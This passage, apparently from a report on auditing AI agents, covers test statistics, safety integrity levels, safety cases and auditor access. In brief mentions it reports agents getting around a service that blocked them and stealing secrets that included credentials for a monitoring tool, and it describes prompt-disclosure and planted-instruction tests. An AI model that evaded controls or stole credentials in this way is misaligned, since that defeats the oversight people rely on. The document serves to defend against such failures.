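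A log detailed enough to reconstruct a run is also a large store of personal data. The recruitment agent's log could hold every applicant's CV, including those the employer has since deleted from its main system. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data deleted. But deleting an entry from a chained log breaks the chain. Logs can also leak sensitive information. Naik and colleagues give the examples of phone numbers in widely readable logs and an agent that writes its own keys into them.

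The employer could keep the CVs outside the chain, encrypt each one with its own key, and put only the fingerprint of the encrypted file in the log. When the employer destroys a key, that CV becomes unreadable but the chain stays intact. After that, an auditor can confirm that the agent read the file but cannot check whether it ranked the applicant fairly. Data protection authorities would also have to accept destroying the key as deletion of the CV. Under any technical design, someone still has to decide how long an investigation might reasonably take.

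### What a clean test result can show

After n clean, independent runs, the failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That bound is the value of p at which the chance of n clean runs in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs. Even then, a company that carries out 1,000 runs a day at that rate should expect a failure about every ten days.

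The computing is affordable, since 100 machines can complete 30,000 ten-minute runs in about two days. Making the runs independent and representative is much harder, because repeating 30 tasks 1,000 times each does not test 30,000 different situations.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the best published study of agents' reliability, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It ran each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. It also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail with 20% probability. Even if a model had succeeded in all 825 runs of the general-assistant tasks without these changes, that would only have shown that its failure rate was probably below about one in 275.

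Their results give another reason not to rely on single tests. They scored consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months. Most models performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. An auditor who tests only one wording could therefore pass an agent that fails when a customer phrases the request another way.

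The newest models broke the customer-service rules less often, but Rabanser and colleagues used another language model to judge the violations and did not test deliberate attacks. They also kept safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

### Changing models and adaptive opponents

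The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate p stays the same. When a supplier replaces the model inside an agent, the old runs no longer measure the new agent's failure rate. At 1,000 runs a day, a company needs 30 days to collect 30,000, so monthly model updates make the evidence obsolete as soon as it is complete. Under the AgentStripes rules, an assessment lapses with each new release. Evidence from runs also lapses if the model behind the agent changes, and an assessment more than a year old must be repeated before it is reused.

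An attacker also breaks the assumption, by searching for conditions in which the agent fails. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model. The test measured how often the model disclosed an email address placed in its context. The rate was 0% with no prompting, 51% after one example of a disclosure, and 84% after three.

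The model is obsolete, but the statistical lesson still holds. An auditor who ran only the first test might have collected 30,000 clean results and certified a disclosure rate below one in 10,000. The average across the three tests is 45%, which doesn't describe any of them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a system by its worst result, which is a better rule when an attacker can choose the conditions.

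An agent can itself adapt to get around controls. OpenAI's agents, for example, got past a rebuilt package service that had just blocked three test requests. Auditors therefore need to use test cases that neither the developer nor the agent has seen, and to keep replacing them.

Testing a control outside the model is easier than testing the model. A rule that refuses any payment to an unregistered account works the same way whichever model proposes the payment. An auditor can read the code, test unusual cases and retest only when the rule or its surroundings change. The auditor still has to look for ways around the rule, and a stronger model may find one that its predecessor missed.

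### Integrity levels and shared causes

Engineers in the process industries set numerical targets for safeguards under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a risk assessment determines which level a safeguard needs. For example, if an accident would happen once a year without a safeguard and society will tolerate one in 500 years, the safeguard may fail at most once in 500 demands, which requires SIL 2.

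The table gives the limits for safeguards that have to act no more than once a year. The last column applies the 3/n rule.

| Level | Highest chance of failure on demand | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Many controls on agents would have to act frequently. For such controls, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years for one system or about four months for a hundred copies running at once.

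Companies often hope to reach such figures by adding layers. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. The joint rate is then

0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.11%,

about eleven times higher. A third safeguard with the same shared cause barely helps, because the shared part alone is 0.1%. Reducing the shared causes from a tenth of failures to a hundredth brings the two-layer figure down to about 0.02%, a fivefold improvement without any new layer.

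To find shared causes of failure, an auditor can list everything that two controls have in common, such as a credential, a server, an administrator or an AI model. She then disables or takes over each item in a test and counts how many controls fail. At OpenAI in July, agents stole secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool, so this test would have exposed a serious dependency.

Probably no one can assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to an agent as a whole. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI because its behaviour is so uncertain, and they mention long-standing reservations about SILs even in conventional engineering. Rabanser and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement and suggest that an agent should reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it goes into service. These scores would help a company choose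 between two agents, but they describe behaviour under ordinary conditions and do not bound the risk of a rare or deliberate failure.

The figures make more sense for individual controls, because an engineer can estimate how often a gateway's hardware fails. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 deals with it mainly through design and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels. A regulator could adopt the same approach for enforcement points and shutdown mechanisms. It is prudent to assume that the model will sometimes output the harmful call, and the controls have to work when it does.

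### How far code and settings can take an auditor

The AgentStripes assessment tested how much an outsider can learn about an agent without running it. It rates 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and separately grades the evidence for each one. The evidence grades go from documents to code, the developer's own runs, and finally independent tests. Fixed rules then give the agent between 0 and 7 stripes. An agent cannot get more than two stripes without evidence from runs.

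Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public projects, using only code and documentation. Three instances of a language model judged each project. Of the 18 projects that received a definite level, 17 got one stripe and one got two. The most common safety shortfalls were missing isolation for code the agent runs (16 projects) and weak control of actions with real consequences (15 projects).

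The other 12 projects had no definite level because the judges had not seen the files they needed. Every missing file or passage existed in the project but had been left out to meet the assessment's length limit. When a second panel judged the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels matched. When the selection of files also changed, only 11 of 22 matched, no better than chance.

This is strong evidence that the choice of files can determine an audit's result, but it does little to show whether the levels are right. The method's developers tested it themselves, on projects whose results they had seen before they settled the rules, and no human raters took part. They confirmed that 99% of the judges' quotations existed in the files, but did not confirm that the quotations supported the ratings.

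Static files also don't show which settings the live system uses. A company may download a framework with approval switched off and then turn it on, or the reverse. An auditor therefore needs the settings from the machines that run the agent, and can compare their fingerprint with that of the version the company approved. This comparison takes seconds, so the company could run it every hour and log the result.

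For run-based evidence, AgentStripes sets minimum tests, with every scenario repeated at least five times and no failures allowed:

- For limits on run length, the assessor uses tasks that would otherwise never end, such as one with a tool that always fails.
- For isolation, at least ten programs that the developer has not seen try to read secrets, write outside the workspace or open a network connection.
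- For planted instructions, there are at least 20 attacks, also unseen by the developer, and none may trigger an action with real consequences.

Trying each of twenty attacks five times gives 100 runs, which can show at best that the failure rate is below 3%. That would catch a control that is missing or switched off, as in several of the 2026 incidents, but it would not be enough for an agent that can move millions of dollars.

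### Safety cases

A safety case connects separate pieces of evidence to the claim they are supposed to support. For the invoice company, the claim could be that no agent can pay an account outside the supplier register. The argument is that every payment passes through the enforcement point (based on network settings), the enforcement point refuses unregistered accounts (based on 300 clean tests), and no agent can edit the register (based on permissions). A fraudster could defeat all three safeguards by persuading an employee to edit the register. This gap is obvious once the argument is written out, but none of the tests would have revealed it.

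Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues reviewed the research on safety cases for frontier AI and found that it departs from established practice. Most of it tries to justify a finished model at release, whereas in other industries the case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They give the example of aircraft, whose safety depends on engineering decisions throughout development rather than on test flights alone.

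They also criticise the quality of some arguments. One published example goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Their alternative covers two hazards, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and divides the controls for each among development, deployment and the period after deployment.

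The critique by Feakins and colleagues is persuasive about what the term should mean, but it is conceptual and doesn't compare companies that use life-cycle safety cases with companies that don't. They also oppose turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because the method depends on adapting to each system. That objection has less force against fixed tests for individual controls. A regulator can require every operator to prove that its outbound connections are blocked, and ask it to explain in a safety case why its controls are sufficient together.

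### Who audits, and what they can see

An auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one who helped design the controls would be assessing their own work. AgentStripes reserves its highest level for tests by a third party independent of both the developer and the assessor. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors, limiting how many years one firm can serve the same client, and publishing the results for critical controls.

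An independent audit has little value if the company decides what the auditor sees. METR's investigators at OpenAI worked with dates and data that the company had selected, and the AgentStripes results suggest how much selection can matter. Auditors need the right to choose the files, dates and machines they examine, and to send their own test calls. This access creates a security risk, since an auditor's account could be stolen. The account should be read-only where possible and expire at the end of each visit, and test calls should use a separate credential that cannot move real money.

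Competence may be the scarcest of the three. Auditing the invoice agent requires knowledge of networks, access control, statistics and payments, and few people have all four. A regulator could test prospective auditors by giving them a working system with ten planted faults, such as a shared credential or a disabled approval rule, and counting how many they find. Language models can help auditors read long logs, but a model from the same family as the agent might miss the same things the agent does.

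Auditors' methods need scrutiny too. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work at the audit firm Eticas, have published the full thresholds for one worked example but kept most of the others private. A company that fails under an unpublished threshold can't easily check or challenge the result. Auditors are justified in keeping test cases secret so that developers can't prepare for them, but they should publish the thresholds.

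### The charge that audits reward paperwork

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. The AgentStripes results suggest that assessments can easily rely on documents. Of the 22 projects that met the basic requirements, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one of them. When Naik and colleagues recalculated the results with a rule that most requirements needed evidence from code, 12 of the 30 levels fell. Much of the drop concerned whether outsiders could run the agent from its instructions, which is less serious than a missing safety control.

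Scoring systems can have the same bias. AgentStripes multiplies each rating by a credit for its evidence, 0.5 for documents and 0.7 for code. A strong safeguard that is only documented therefore scores 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 for an adequate one implemented in code. The separate requirement for evidence from runs limits this problem at higher levels, but a regulator should give no credit for a critical control that nobody has tested.

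Documents are useful to an auditor because they contain claims she can try to disprove. If a company's policy is that credentials expire after five minutes, she can try to use one that is six minutes old.

An audit is useful only if managers have to act on it. At Barings, internal auditors reported the weaknesses in Leeson's office the year before the collapse, but management didn't fix them promptly. If a critical control fails a test, the agent should therefore lose access to whatever that control protects until the same auditor repeats the test and the control passes.
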